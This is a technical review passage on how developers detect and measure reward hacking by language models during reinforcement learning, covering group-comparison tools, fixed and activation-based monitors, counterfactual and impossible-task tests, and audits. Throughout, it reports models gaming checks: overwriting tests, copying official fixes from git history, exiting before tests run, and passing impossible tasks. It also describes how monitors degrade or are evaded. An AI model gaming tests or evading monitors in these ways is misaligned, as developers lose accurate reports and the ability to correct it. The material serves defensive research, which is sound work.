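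A third batch can be used to test whether G and B stay fixed. Katz-Samuels and colleagues point out that three linearly independent distributions can't all be mixtures of the same two. If G and B stay fixed across three checkpoints, the ratio of the first change to the second must be the same for every behaviour. Suppose the model overwrites the test file in 10%, then 30%, then 50% of rollouts, which is two equal steps. If it checks its answers in 60%, then 50%, then 20% of rollouts, those steps are unequal, so G or B must have changed. This test requires no labels, but it can't show which of the two changed.

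### Hodoscope

Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, built a practical tool around group comparisons. It takes records of AI agents' work from at least two groups, such as different models on the same benchmark or one model on different tasks. Hodoscope doesn't decide what counts as misbehaviour. It shows a human reviewer which actions are unusually common in one group, as follows:

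1. Split each record into individual actions, such as running a command or editing a file.
2. Have a language model summarise what each action did and why, in about ten words each, without naming the particular software project. Otherwise, actions might cluster by project.
3. Convert each summary into a text embedding and use t-SNE to place the embeddings on a two-dimensional map. Smaller groups receive extra weight at this stage, so that larger ones don't dominate the layout.
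4. Estimate how densely each group's actions fill each part of the map, and subtract the average density of the other groups.
5. Colour the regions where the chosen group is overrepresented, and let the reviewer click on points to read the original actions.

The tool can also suggest a reading order. It favours actions from overrepresented regions that are far from those already on the list, so the reviewer doesn't keep reading examples of the same trick. Processing 11,855 actions cost about $35.

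If the groups share the same kinds of honest and hacking actions, the density difference in step 4 is approximately

(h₁ − h̄)(b − g)

Here h₁ is the share of hacks among the chosen group's actions, h̄ is the average share in the other groups, and b and g are the densities of hacking and honest actions. This is the two-batch formula with the average of several groups as the second batch.

Zhong and colleagues tested Hodoscope on three benchmarks. Commit0 removes code from software libraries and asks agents to rewrite it, but the project history still contained the original code. ImpossibleBench consists of coding tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating. SWE-bench consists of real software bugs, and a faulty set-up let a model called iQuest-Coder-V1 find the official fixes in the project history.

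The table shows the average number of actions a reviewer would read, up to and including the first confirmed hack. The "no comparison" version still favours dense regions of the map but ignores the other groups.

| Benchmark | Groups compared | Hacks among the chosen group's actions | Hodoscope | No comparison | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | MiniMax-M2.5 and 14 other models | 17.3% | 1 | 1 | 6 |
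| ImpossibleBench | GPT-5 on impossible and ordinary tasks | 1.1% | 4 | 62 | 91 |
| SWE-bench | iQuest-Coder-V1 and four other models | 3.3% | 3 | 4 | 29 |

The comparison made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench, and even there the figure of 62 varied widely between repeats. On the other two benchmarks, the hacks formed clusters dense enough to find without the comparison. On SWE-bench, the visible cluster was 79 "git log" commands, which list a project's past changes. These commands made up 2.0% of the model's actions, and the 3.3% in the table also includes a related command.

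HDBSCAN, a standard clustering method, did worse than Hodoscope on all three benchmarks, even though it also compared the chosen group with the others and the researchers tuned it using the correct labels. It looked for actions that didn't fit the other groups' clusters, so it couldn't distinguish a single unusual action from a trick that the chosen group used repeatedly.

Hodoscope counts actions, and hacks can be a small minority of actions even when most rollouts contain one, because a hacking rollout can also include many ordinary steps, such as reading files. GPT-5 could pass the impossible tasks only by cheating, but just 1.1% of its actions on them changed a test file, the only kind of hack the researchers counted. None of the three cases involved a group in which most actions were hacks, so the results don't show how well Hodoscope would work on such a group.

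### An exploit that every group uses

If every group uses an exploit equally often, h₁ equals h̄ and the density difference disappears. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and their Commit0 result shows how close a comparison can come to it. After the benchmark's maintainers removed the old code from the project history, five models scored lower:

| Model | Before the fix | After the fix |
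|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.0% | 18.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 62.5% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 31.2% | 18.8% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 18.8% | 6.2% |

The exploit stood out because MiniMax-M2.5 used it far more than the average model. If all 15 models had copied the old code equally often, comparing them would not have revealed the exploit, even though every score would have been inflated. The evidence that the other four models cheated is weaker. All the scores are close to multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests there were 16 tasks, so each of those models lost only about two tasks, and some of that loss could be chance.

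The same problem would arise with several training runs where the model found the same loophole, or with two late checkpoints of one run. A better comparison group has less opportunity or ability to hack, such as an early checkpoint, a weaker model or the same tasks with a suspected loophole closed. This group can still contain some hacking, as long as it contains less than the group being monitored.

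### Differences that are not misbehaviour

Most differences between two models have nothing to do with hacking. A team at Google DeepMind built "diffing agents", language models that send prompts to two other models and look for consistent differences in their answers. When the team compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3 Pro, the most interesting findings included that the models preferred different algorithms for computing Fibonacci numbers and that the newer model used more emojis when asked to sound enthusiastic. In a comparison of two smaller models, one ended every response with an extra blank line.

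These agents rarely reported differences between identical models, and for subtle changes they almost always did better than an agent that examined only one model. But real differences can still distract an agent from the important one. The team also tested a version of Gemma-2-9b that other researchers had trained to assume that its user was female. The agent noticed that this model gave shorter answers with less formatting, but it missed the assumption about gender. The team attributes this to the many side effects of the model's training. Reinforcement learning can have many side effects too, so a comparison of checkpoints could miss a hack in the same way.

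A human reviewer has to sort the harmful differences from the harmless ones, and a language model may not be a reliable substitute. When Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 an agent using "git log" to find the official fix, the model called this "a routine investigation step" and identified the cheating only after they described the exploit.

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, adding six examples found through Hodoscope to its instructions raised its AUROC on ImpossibleBench from 0.62 to 0.68. But the same examples lowered the AUROC of GPT-5.4-mini, a much stronger judge, from 0.97 to 0.93, perhaps because they made it less sensitive to other kinds of cheating.

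A developer who suspects a particular loophole can also close it and run the model again, as the Commit0 maintainers did. The model's score should fall if it was relying on the loophole, but not if it merely prefers emojis or a different algorithm. MiniMax-M2.5's score fell by 31 percentage points and its running time rose from 376 to 1,404 seconds, which is strong evidence that it had been copying code instead of writing it.

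## Do monitors fixed before the run still work when hacking dominates?

A fixed monitor makes errors at the same rates in a batch with 92% hacks as in one with 8%, provided that G and B stay the same. But late in a run, when most rollouts are hacks, a flagged rollout is almost certainly a hack, and one that passes may well be a hack too. Training also tends to change the rollouts, so the error rates can drift without anyone noticing.

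### What a verdict means as hacking spreads

Because a fixed monitor scores each rollout without reference to the others, its true positive rate t and false positive rate f don't depend on the hack share h. The share does affect how many of the flagged rollouts are hacks. By Bayes' theorem,

chance that a flagged rollout is a hack = ht / (ht + (1 − h)f)

chance that a passed rollout is honest = (1 − h)(1 − f) / ((1 − h)(1 − f) + h(1 − t))

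The table applies these formulas to a monitor that catches 80% of hacks and wrongly flags 10% of honest rollouts.

| Hack share | Flagged, out of 1,000 | Hacks among the flagged | Honest among the passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 156 | 41% | 98% |
| 0.50 | 450 | 89% | 82% |
| 0.92 | 744 | 99% | 28% |

A flag from this monitor always multiplies the odds that a rollout is a hack by t/f, which is 8. A pass multiplies them by (1 − t)/(1 − f), or about 0.22. At h = 0.92 the odds start at 11.5 to 1, so a pass only lowers them to about 2.6 to 1.

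A second check therefore needs to cover flagged rollouts early in a run and passed rollouts late in the run. Checking the passed rollouts matters most to a developer who wants to retrain the model on them. At h = 0.92, nearly three quarters of the passed rollouts would be hacks. For 90% of them to be honest, the monitor would have to catch 99.1% of hacks at the same false positive rate.

### Estimating the hack share from the flag rate

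The fraction of rollouts that the monitor flags, F, is ht + (1 − h)f. Solving for h gives

h = (F − f) / (t − f)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, in *Estimating Prevalence from the Results of a Screening Test*, to work out how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. If the monitor above flags 74.4% of a batch, the estimated hack share is (0.744 − 0.1)/(0.8 − 0.1), or 0.92. With 1,000 rollouts and known error rates, the standard error is about two percentage points. This method needs both error rates, and measuring them takes labelled examples of hacking and non-hacking rollouts, whereas mixture proportion estimation needs only a trusted sample.

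The estimate is only as good as those rates. If t and f have changed by Δt and Δf since the developer measured them, the estimate is off by

(hΔt + (1 − h)Δf) / (t − f)

If the true share is 92% and the monitor now catches only 60% of hacks instead of 80%, the formula returns 66%. A rise in the false positive rate from 10% to 20% would move the estimate only to 93%. The reverse is true when hacks are rare. With a true share of 2%, the same rise in false positives would produce an estimate of 16%. The developer should therefore use any labelling effort late in a run to re-measure t, when a random sample also contains plenty of hacks.

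If f and t have not changed, the flag rate must lie between them, apart from sampling error. Checking this requires no labels. If the monitor above flags 87% of a large batch, at least one of its rates has changed.

### Where to put the threshold

Most monitors produce a score, and the developer chooses the threshold that turns it into a verdict. The best threshold depends on the hack share even if the scores don't. Suppose that honest scores average 0, hacks average 2, and both follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. If a missed hack is as bad as a false alarm, the threshold with the fewest errors is

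1 + ½ ln((1 − h)/h)

This gives 2.22 at h = 0.08 and −0.22 at h = 0.92.

| Threshold | Hacks caught | Honest rollouts flagged | Errors at h = 0.08 | Errors at h = 0.92 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.22 | 41% | 1% | 6% | 54% |
| 1 | 84% | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| −0.22 | 99% | 59% | 54% | 6% |

A threshold that suits rare hacks would misclassify more than half of a late batch. But the low threshold also has limited value at h = 0.92, because it flags most of the honest rollouts, and flagging everything would produce an error rate of only 8%. If a missed hack is k times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold falls by a further ½ ln k.

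A developer can use one threshold with known error rates to estimate h, then use that estimate to choose a second threshold for classifying rollouts. The verdicts then depend on the batch only through the estimate of h, and the ranking of the rollouts stays fixed. Flagging the top 5% of every batch is a much worse way to adapt, because at h = 0.92 it would catch at most 5.4% of the hacks.

### A trusted model as the reference

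A fixed monitor needs a baseline for normal behaviour from outside the current batch. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan and colleagues (2022) proposed using a trusted policy, a model that humans have checked and found acceptable, as the baseline. They had in mind applications such as traffic control, where developers may rarely observe the true reward.

In the Polynomaly benchmark, a detector receives a trusted policy and several others, and must label each of those "acceptable" or "problematic". The researchers used small to medium-sized models as trusted policies because these had earned a reasonable true reward without hacking. The detector judges whole models rather than single rollouts, so a model that hacks all the time should be easier to recognise than one that hacks occasionally. However, the trusted policy's reward is acceptable but not optimal, so another policy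 may differ from it because it is better.

### The effort score

The effort score of Wang, Joshi and colleagues uses the model before training as its reference and judges individual rollouts. It rests on the idea that a model exploits a loophole when doing so is easier than solving the problem. Length is a poor measure of this, since a model that copies an answer can still write pages of plausible reasoning. The researchers instead measure how much of the reasoning the model needs:

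1. Take a response that earned the reward and cut off its reasoning at several points, each a percentage of the full length.
2. At each cut, close the reasoning and make the model answer at once. For maths, sample five answers. For programming, generate one program.
3. Compute the average reward at each cut. For a program, this is the fraction of tests it passes, or 1 if it exploits the loophole.
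4. Plot the reward against the percentage of reasoning kept. The area under this curve is the effort score.
5. Flag the response if its score is above the average for the initial model.

A high score therefore means low effort. For example, a model that has copied the answer might earn an average reward of 0.8 when its reasoning is cut off after the first fifth and 1 at every later cut, for a score close to 1. An honest response might earn almost nothing until the last fifth.

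The method also worked on a second loophole, in which the scorer accepted any negative number. Some models learned to reason normally and then put a minus sign in front of the answer. A language model that read the reasoning detected little wrong with it, but the shortened responses already gave negative answers and so scored high.

The main single-model test used a Qwen2.5-3B model trained on problems with leaked answers. It mixed the model's responses to problems with and without leaks. On maths, the effort score reached an F1 near 1.0, compared with about 0.7 for a 72-billion-parameter model that read the reasoning. On programming, the respective figures were about 0.6 and less than 0.1. In another experiment, F1 rose above 0.8 once hacking began, even though only about a quarter of the maths problems had leaked answers.

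These scores may overstate how well the method works. F1 can rise with the hack share, and many of the honest examples came from problems without a leak, so a monitor could also do well just by recognising which problems had one. The repair experiment by Wang, Pham and colleagues was harder in this respect because every maths problem had a leaked answer. In that experiment, the responses the effort score selected seemed no more honest than unfiltered ones.

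An average is an odd choice of threshold, since about half of the initial model's own responses will normally exceed it. The researchers justify it by arguing that the initial model earns rewards mainly on easy problems, while training adds harder ones on which honest solutions need more of the reasoning. In one run without a loophole, the average score did fall during training. If it stayed level, the false positive rate would be around one half. Even with perfect recall, only 15% of flags would then be correct at h = 0.08, compared with 96% at h = 0.92.

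#### Searching for the loophole

To find out what the model was exploiting, Wang, Joshi and colleagues standardised the scores, ran K-means with two groups, and gave samples from both groups to a language model. The language model correctly identified the leaked ID numbers. When they grouped the responses by the reasoning monitor's verdicts instead, it didn't find the loophole.

The search was less open than it sounds, because the instructions already stated that hacking cases typically have hints at the beginning of the problem, which is nearly the answer. The search also works within a batch, so it can fail on a lopsided batch even if the threshold from the initial model still works.

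#### When the initial model already hacks

If the initial model sometimes hacks, the threshold rises and the monitor becomes less sensitive. Suppose honest responses score 0.3 on average and hacks 0.9. The threshold is 0.3 if none of the initial responses are hacks and 0.6 if half are. This could easily happen to a model whose earlier training included some hacks, as in the experiments of Moya and colleagues. The researchers suggest setting the threshold on a small set of problems that developers believe have no loopholes, or using a percentile instead of the average, but haven't tested either.

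Scores can also rise without any hacking. A model may learn to keep reasoning after it has found the answer, which makes the early part of its reasoning look sufficient. On multiple-choice questions, it may guess the answer and use the reasoning only to justify it. The researchers propose measuring the first effect on clean problems and adjusting the threshold accordingly, but they have also left this for later work.

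### A monitor that learned from invented hacks

Ustaomeroglu and Qu built their monitor with Representational Effective Theory (RET), a method for summarising what happens inside a language model as it writes. A small network reads the model's activations up to the current token and compresses them into 128 numbers. A second network predicts the next set of numbers from the current one, which encourages the summary to keep what matters for the next step. To make the monitor, they added labelled examples and trained the first of the 128 numbers to be high during hacking.

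The monitor's training examples had to be written before the model began to hack. The coding model, GPT-OSS-20B, received a description of three exploits and an instruction not to use them. The exploits were returning an object that counts as equal to anything, exiting the program before the tests finish, and altering the test report. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 1,035 solutions with reasoning, of which 534 used an exploit, 247 considered one and rejected it, and 254 never mentioned one. The researchers then trained the monitor on GPT-OSS-20B's activations as it read these texts. The monitor learned from the 247 rejections that considering an exploit is different from using it.

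The model hacked in 5 of 1,995 responses before reinforcement learning and in 970 responses afterwards. The test of the frozen monitor used 553 later responses. The monitor caught all 278 labelled hacks among them and wrongly flagged 14 of the other 275, a false positive rate of about 5%.

Only half of these responses were hacks, so this didn't test a batch dominated by hacking. For a fixed monitor, though, we can calculate what the same rates would mean at h = 0.92. A flag would be right 99.6% of the time. The monitor missed none of the 278 hacks, which is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 1%. Even at that rate, roughly 88% of the passed rollouts would be honest. That would be good enough to select rollouts for retraining, whereas the monitor in the first table would be useless for this.

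The researchers also trained versions of the monitor on the later model's own responses, its own activations, or both. All of them caught every hack with a similar number of false alarms, so preparing the monitor in advance seems to have reduced its accuracy very little. However, the experiment covers one modest update to one model, and the researchers had some knowledge of the later model when they prepared the monitor. They acknowledge that its outputs partly informed the threshold for flagging a response, which is at least 20 tokens scoring above 0.7. They had also read some of its responses before they designed the instructions for the synthetic examples.

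Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, tested a fixed monitor over a wider range. They fine-tuned three models on data in which 0%, 5%, 10%, 50%, 90% or 100% of the examples showed reward hacking. They trained the monitor only on the 0% and 100% versions, then applied it to the rest. Measured against GPT-4o's judgements, the monitor's F1 was 0.76 to 0.91 for the 5% models and 0.86 to 0.94 for the 90% models.

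These results show no sign of the collapse seen with the clustering methods on maths problems. But the percentages describe the training data, and the share of responses in which the models hacked may have been quite different. F1 also depends on that share, so a steady score could hide some decline in monitor performance.

### Do a model's activations keep their meaning?

A monitor that reads activations depends on the model continuing to represent things the same way. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, tested this on two small models that could rewrite the tests for their programming problems. They wrote pairs of everyday sentences that differed only in whether someone was taking an illegitimate shortcut. The average difference in activations within each pair defines a "shortcut direction", and a rollout's score is how far its activations extend along that direction. They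 used the same method to find directions for deception and for awareness of being evaluated.

When recomputed after reinforcement learning, the three directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with the original (a turn of no more than about eight degrees), whether or not the model had learned to hack. The shortcut score separated hacks from other rollouts with an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.51 to 0.57 for unrelated directions such as formality. In runs where the model couldn't edit the tests, the average score stayed level, which is some evidence that the false positive rate would also stay level.

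These results are encouraging because the sentences had nothing to do with programming, so nobody had to anticipate the exploit in detail. The models even changed tactics during training, first replacing the tests with ones their own code couldn't pass, and later with print statements that always succeeded.

A much broader study is less reassuring. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained simple classifiers on the activations of two models to detect four things, including harmful requests and personal information. Duan then froze the classifiers, updated the models in 12 ways, and tested each classifier again. Compressing a model by storing its weights less precisely did little harm to the classifiers' performance, but fine-tuning often made it worse. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the type of fine-tuning, and ended below 0.70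 in about 14%.

The damage depended heavily on what the classifier was designed to detect. Drops of at least 0.05 occurred in 57% of cases for the personal information classifier, but in only 8% for the classifier of requests that a model should refuse. Duan suggests that narrow features are easier to displace than broad ones. That could explain why the two studies' results differ, since a shortcut is a broad concept. None of Duan's classifiers was designed to detect reward hacking, and none of the updates used reinforcement learning.

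AUROC also understated the practical loss. For harmful requests, it fell by a median of only 0.024, but recall at a 1% false positive rate fell by ten percentage points.

Duan recovered a median of 98% of the lost accuracy by retraining the classifiers on the updated model, so the information was still there in a different form. Duan also restored accuracy without labels by running the old and new models on the same prompts, fitting a map from the new activations back to the old ones, and applying the frozen classifier to the result. In a separate set of 216 cases, this method repaired all 111 that needed it. A case counted as repaired if the method recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or brought it above 0.70. The current share of hacks doesn't affect this repair because both models are run on the same text.

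### Hacks the monitor wasn't built for

All the hacks in the RET test belonged to the three types that the monitor had learned to recognise. The labels came from rules that searched for those same types, so we cannot infer from the monitor's perfect recall whether it would catch other types. In a separate experiment, Ustaomeroglu and Qu used the monitor to steer the model away from hacking as it wrote. The three exploits disappeared, but some responses still returned memorised test answers. One program counted how often the tests had called it and gave the expected outputs in order.

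A change in the format of the rollouts can reduce a monitor's catch rate as much as a new exploit can. Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, trained a small network on records of AI agents that worked on command-line tasks and sometimes hacked them. At a false positive rate of 5%, their monitor caught 83% of hacks. When they removed the agents' written reasoning from the records, it caught 8.5%. A new network trained on records without reasoning caught 23%, so much of the drop came from losing the information in the reasoning, and the rest came from the change in format.

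Training could plausibly cause a similar change. In one of the effort score experiments, the smallest model learned a hack that skipped the reasoning, so the method had nothing to measure. Suppose such a change affected Belenky and colleagues' monitor in a run with 92% hacks. If the monitor's false positive rate stayed at 5% and the developer still assumed that it caught 83% of hacks, the Rogan–Gladen formula would estimate the hack share at about 4%.

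### Training against the monitor

Developers may also want to use a monitor's verdicts in training, for example by penalising flagged rollouts or leaving them out. This can suppress hacking but can also weaken the monitor. Wong and colleagues tried both approaches with language-model judges and with classifiers that read activations, on programming, medical questions and short biographies. On the programming task, most runs with simple penalties still ended in hacking.

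A monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted its accuracy during the run. In the biography task, where the hack was to pad the text with invented facts, one classifier caught 68% of hacks in its training data but only about 30% of those that emerged during the run. More capable judges stayed more accurate, even though all the judges had scored about the same beforehand. Keeping a second judge out of training is a sensible but incomplete precaution, because judges that played no part in training also became less accurate.

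The researchers recommend choosing monitors for their robustness, setting sensitive thresholds and including easier problems. When the monitor is a classifier that reads activations, they advise discarding flagged rollouts instead of penalising them. No intervention fully prevented hacking without reducing performance. All the experiments used one model with 4 billion parameters.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu found that how a developer uses the monitor in training strongly affects whether it keeps working. When they used the RET monitor to adjust the rewards, hacking stayed near zero for 720 steps in all three runs, and the monitor still flagged nearly all of the 278 original hacks when these were run through the trained models. When they built a penalty into the training objective instead, the monitor flagged none of those responses by step 720. Its AUROC for individual tokens was still above 0.99,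 so it separated hacking from honest text almost as well as before, but the scores had fallen below the old threshold. A new threshold might restore the monitor, though the researchers haven't yet tested whether it would keep working as training continued.

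## How can hacks be recognised without asking what is common?

A developer can recognise a hack by changing the task or the scoring and checking whether the model still succeeds. This test gives a rollout the same result whether 8% or 92% of the others are hacks. It requires some prior knowledge, such as where the loophole is or which grader to trust. Without that knowledge, people can label a small random sample. A few dozen labels are enough to estimate the share of hacks fairly well, but late in a run the sample will contain very few honest rollouts.

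### Closing the loophole

Wang, Joshi and colleagues define a hack as a response that earns the reward only while the loophole exists. They check this with one of two counterfactual tests. If the answer has leaked, the swapped-answer test replaces it with a wrong one. This is stricter than deleting the leaked answer, because a model that relies on the leak will probably copy the wrong answer. If the scorer is at fault, they apply a corrected scorer to the original response. For example, one of their scorers accepted any program containing the keyword "else", and the corrected version accepts only programs that pass the tests.

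Rescoring uses the original response, but swapping the leaked answer requires a new response, which can cause errors. If a model can solve a problem honestly in 70% of attempts, 30% of its honest successes will fail on the second attempt and count as hacks. With a true hack share of 8%, the measured share would be about 36%. With a true share of 92%, it would be 94%, so this error matters much less late in a run, when hacks are common. Retrying several times reduces it. The opposite error is harder to remove. A response that copied the leaked answer will count as honest if the model could also have solved the problem.

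The main limitation of a counterfactual test is that the developer must know the loophole, and closing one may leave others open. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, tested coding models on software problems in an environment designed to stop the answer from leaking. Nearly every model still tried to find it, especially on the hardest problems. The models searched the project history for the official fix, then the version-control system's underlying storage, then the whole file system. If a developer closes only the first route and the model succeeds through the second, the test will count the result as honest.

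Researchers can plant loopholes in tasks instead of searching for them. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) built hacks into command-line tasks so that a program can detect their use. But a model's use of one planted shortcut is a poor guide to its use of others. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, judges classified 82.5% of submissions as hacks on one type of task and 16.3% on another.

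### Tasks with no honest solution

Impossible tasks let developers detect cheating without knowing in advance how the model will cheat. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) uses a language model to alter the tests of existing programming problems so that the tests contradict the written instructions. A "one-off" change alters one expected value. For instance, a function that should return 2 for a certain input passes the test only if it returns 3. A "conflicting" change adds a second check that contradicts an existing one. The instructions tell the model being tested to follow the specification and leave the tests alone, so any pass counts as cheating.

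This works only if the altered test really is impossible to pass honestly. For tasks from SWE-bench, the researchers ran each altered test on both the official fix and the unrepaired code, and removed the test if at least one of them passed. This removed 8.8% of the one-off tests and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. They couldn't do this for LiveCodeBench, which has no official solutions, so a few honest passes there may count as cheating.

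GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Small changes to the set-up had large effects. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) found in *It's Just a Small Weapon* that training matters too. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, in programming environments that reward hacking.

| Source | Model and tasks | What changed | Cheating rate |
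|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | GPT-5, conflicting LiveCodeBench | Stricter instructions | 92% to 1% |
| Zhong and colleagues | GPT-5, conflicting SWE-bench | Stricter instructions | 66% to 54% |
| Zhong and colleagues | GPT-5, conflicting SWE-bench | Option to report a faulty task | 54% to 9% |
| Zhong and colleagues | o3, conflicting SWE-bench | Option to report a faulty task | 49% to 12% |
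| Khursheed and colleagues | gpt-oss-20b, LiveCodeBench | Training in hackable environments | 3% to 38% |

The option to report a fault matters because a model without it can only cheat or keep failing. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) ran 20,111 agents on ImpossibleBench problems. In every condition, an honest agent could write "ABORT" and explain the fault.

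Cheating rates also differ widely between models. Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more. However, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, saw no clear trend with capability in its own evaluation, and thinks that how developers train a model matters a great deal. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a December 2026 test by the company Gray Swan, which used 25 scenarios with possible shortcuts. Rates ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

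A developer could run impossible tasks on saved checkpoints to see whether a model is learning to cheat. These tasks shouldn't be used in training, because training would reward a hack whenever the model passed. The choice of tasks matters, since gpt-oss-20b's cheating rate on the SWE-bench tasks rose only slightly after the same training.

The hack share of a training run can differ from the cheating rate on these tasks. For example, a model might be able to solve 60% of ordinary tasks honestly and cheat on 54% of impossible ones. Hacks would make up about 26% of its rewarded rollouts on ordinary tasks if it cheated only after an honest attempt failed, and about 66% if it tried to cheat first.

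Impossible tasks also provide confirmed hacks for testing other monitors. Zhong and colleagues tested two language models as monitors on such hacks. The models caught 86% to 89% of them on LiveCodeBench but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench. In one case, the monitor accepted the cheating model's description of its change as "backward compatibility".

### A stricter grader

Open-ended questions, such as requests for medical advice, have no test suite to alter. Developers often train on them with a rubric, a list of criteria that a language model checks. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared this training grader with a panel of three stronger models from different companies. They call their measure the exploitation rate:

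exploitation rate = newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects / all newly credited criteria

A criterion is newly credited if the training grader accepts it now but didn't at the previous checkpoint, 25 training steps earlier. Each criterion counts in proportion to its rubric weight. If a model gains credit for ten equally weighted criteria and all three judges reject four of them, the rate is 40%.

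| Training grader | Subject | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Science | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | Medicine | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | Science | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

With the weak grader, the training reward kept rising while the panel's reward levelled off. Results on a separate medical benchmark support the panel's scores. The model trained with the weak grader reached its best benchmark score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the model trained with the strong grader was still improving at the end.

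The rises in the table are more informative than the levels. Requiring all three judges to reject a criterion makes the rate too low. If each judge independently accepted 10% of undeserved credits, all three would reject only 73% of them. But criteria that have just gained credit probably include many that the grader accepted by chance, which could partly explain why the weak grader's rates were high from the start.

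This method requires a better grader than the one used in training, preferably one that makes different mistakes. The panel's judges also use the same rubric, so they can't detect flaws in it. Even with the strong grader, judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without it preferred the original model's. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate and less concise.

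Running three frontier judges at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal that uses only the model being trained. They sample answers from the model with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how much less likely those answers become when the rubric is removed. The difference shrinks as the model learns to meet the rubric unprompted. In all four runs, the signal closely tracked the panel's reward (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and reached its best value within 100 steps of the panel's peak. The training reward peaked at or near the end of every run, so it gave no useful indication of when to stop training.

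### Stress-testing the score

An evaluator stress test changes a response and measures how much its score moves. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, assume that a deserved score depends on content and not on layout. They make five versions of an answer with different formatting, for example without headings or bullet points, and five with reworded or condensed content. Let Δ_format and Δ_content be the average drops in score. The test statistic is

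G = Δ_format / (Δ_format + Δ_content)

plus a tiny constant in the denominator to avoid division by zero. A high G suggests that the score depends mainly on formatting. Automatic checks reject versions that change the meaning. These checks matter, because the false positive rate rose from 6.2% to 18.3% when the formatting changes failed them.

In one example, a judge gave a well-written summary 8.1 out of 10 and people gave it 7.9. The summary's drops were 0.08 and 0.15, so G is 0.35. The same judge gave a repetitive answer full of bullet points 8.2, while people gave it 5.1. The answer's drops were 0.31 and −0.12, so G is 1.63. G falls outside the researchers' stated range of 0 to 1 whenever rewording improves the score. It also becomes unstable if the two drops nearly cancel.

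On 1,200 human-labelled examples, 17.1% of them hacks, the method had 74.2% precision and 78.6% recall. With the same recall and a false positive rate of 6.2%, over 99% of flags would be correct in a batch with 92% hacks, but only about 28% of the responses that passed would be honest. Akter and colleagues chose the threshold with the best F1 on labelled examples. F1 depends on the share of hacks, so that threshold may also be a poor choice late in a run.

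The developer must decide beforehand which features a model might exploit, so a test of formatting won't catch invented facts in plain paragraphs. The method also works in simulated games and robotics tasks, where slightly altering the physics can expose a policy that depends on a simulator bug. Its precision there was 78.4% and its recall was 81.7%. When an attacker who knew the method tried to evade the language-model version, that version's precision fell to 65.9%.

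### What a small audit can show

If a developer has no suitable test, people can check a random sample of rollouts. If they find 46 hacks among 50 rollouts, the 95% Wilson confidence interval for the hack share runs from about 81% to 97%. This precision depends on the sample size and hardly at all on the batch size, so 50 labels give about as precise an estimate for a million rollouts as for a thousand.

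Even fewer labels are enough to identify which of two groups is hacking, which unlabelled data can't show. If 90% of rollouts are hacks, a random sample of five will contain at least three hacks 99% of the time. So five correct labels are usually enough to tell whether 90% or 10% of rollouts are hacks.

Finding honest rollouts late in a run takes far more work. The chance that n random rollouts are all hacks is hⁿ, so a 95% chance of finding at least one honest rollout requires

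n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(h)

| Hack share | Rollouts to check for a 95% chance of one honest | Average number to check to find 30 honest |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 60 |
| 92% | 36 | 375 |
| 98% | 149 | 1,500 |
| 99% | 299 | 3,000 |

A fixed monitor can shorten the search. If it catches 80% of hacks and wrongly flags 10% of honest rollouts, about 28% of the rollouts it passes are honest at h = 0.92. Checking ten of those gives about the same 95% chance of finding at least one honest rollout as checking 36 random ones. But the monitor passed all the honest rollouts found this way, so they may not be typical.

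A careful audit can substantially change the measured rate of cheating. For *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 attempts individually. Under the standard instructions, 37.1% of passes involved cheating. Earlier audits of the same benchmark had reported cheating in 0.3% of logs and 3.4% of successful attempts. Those audits covered different models and conditions, so better auditing may explain only part of the difference.

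### When the labels are wrong

Those calculations assume correct labels. If auditors missed 30% of hacks but never labelled an honest rollout as a hack, and the true hack share were 92%, they would find about 32 hacks among 50 rollouts, with a confidence interval of 50% to 76%. Labelling more rollouts would narrow the interval around the wrong value, about 64%. Only 22% of the rollouts they labelled honest would be honest, so a sample built from those rollouts could not be trusted.

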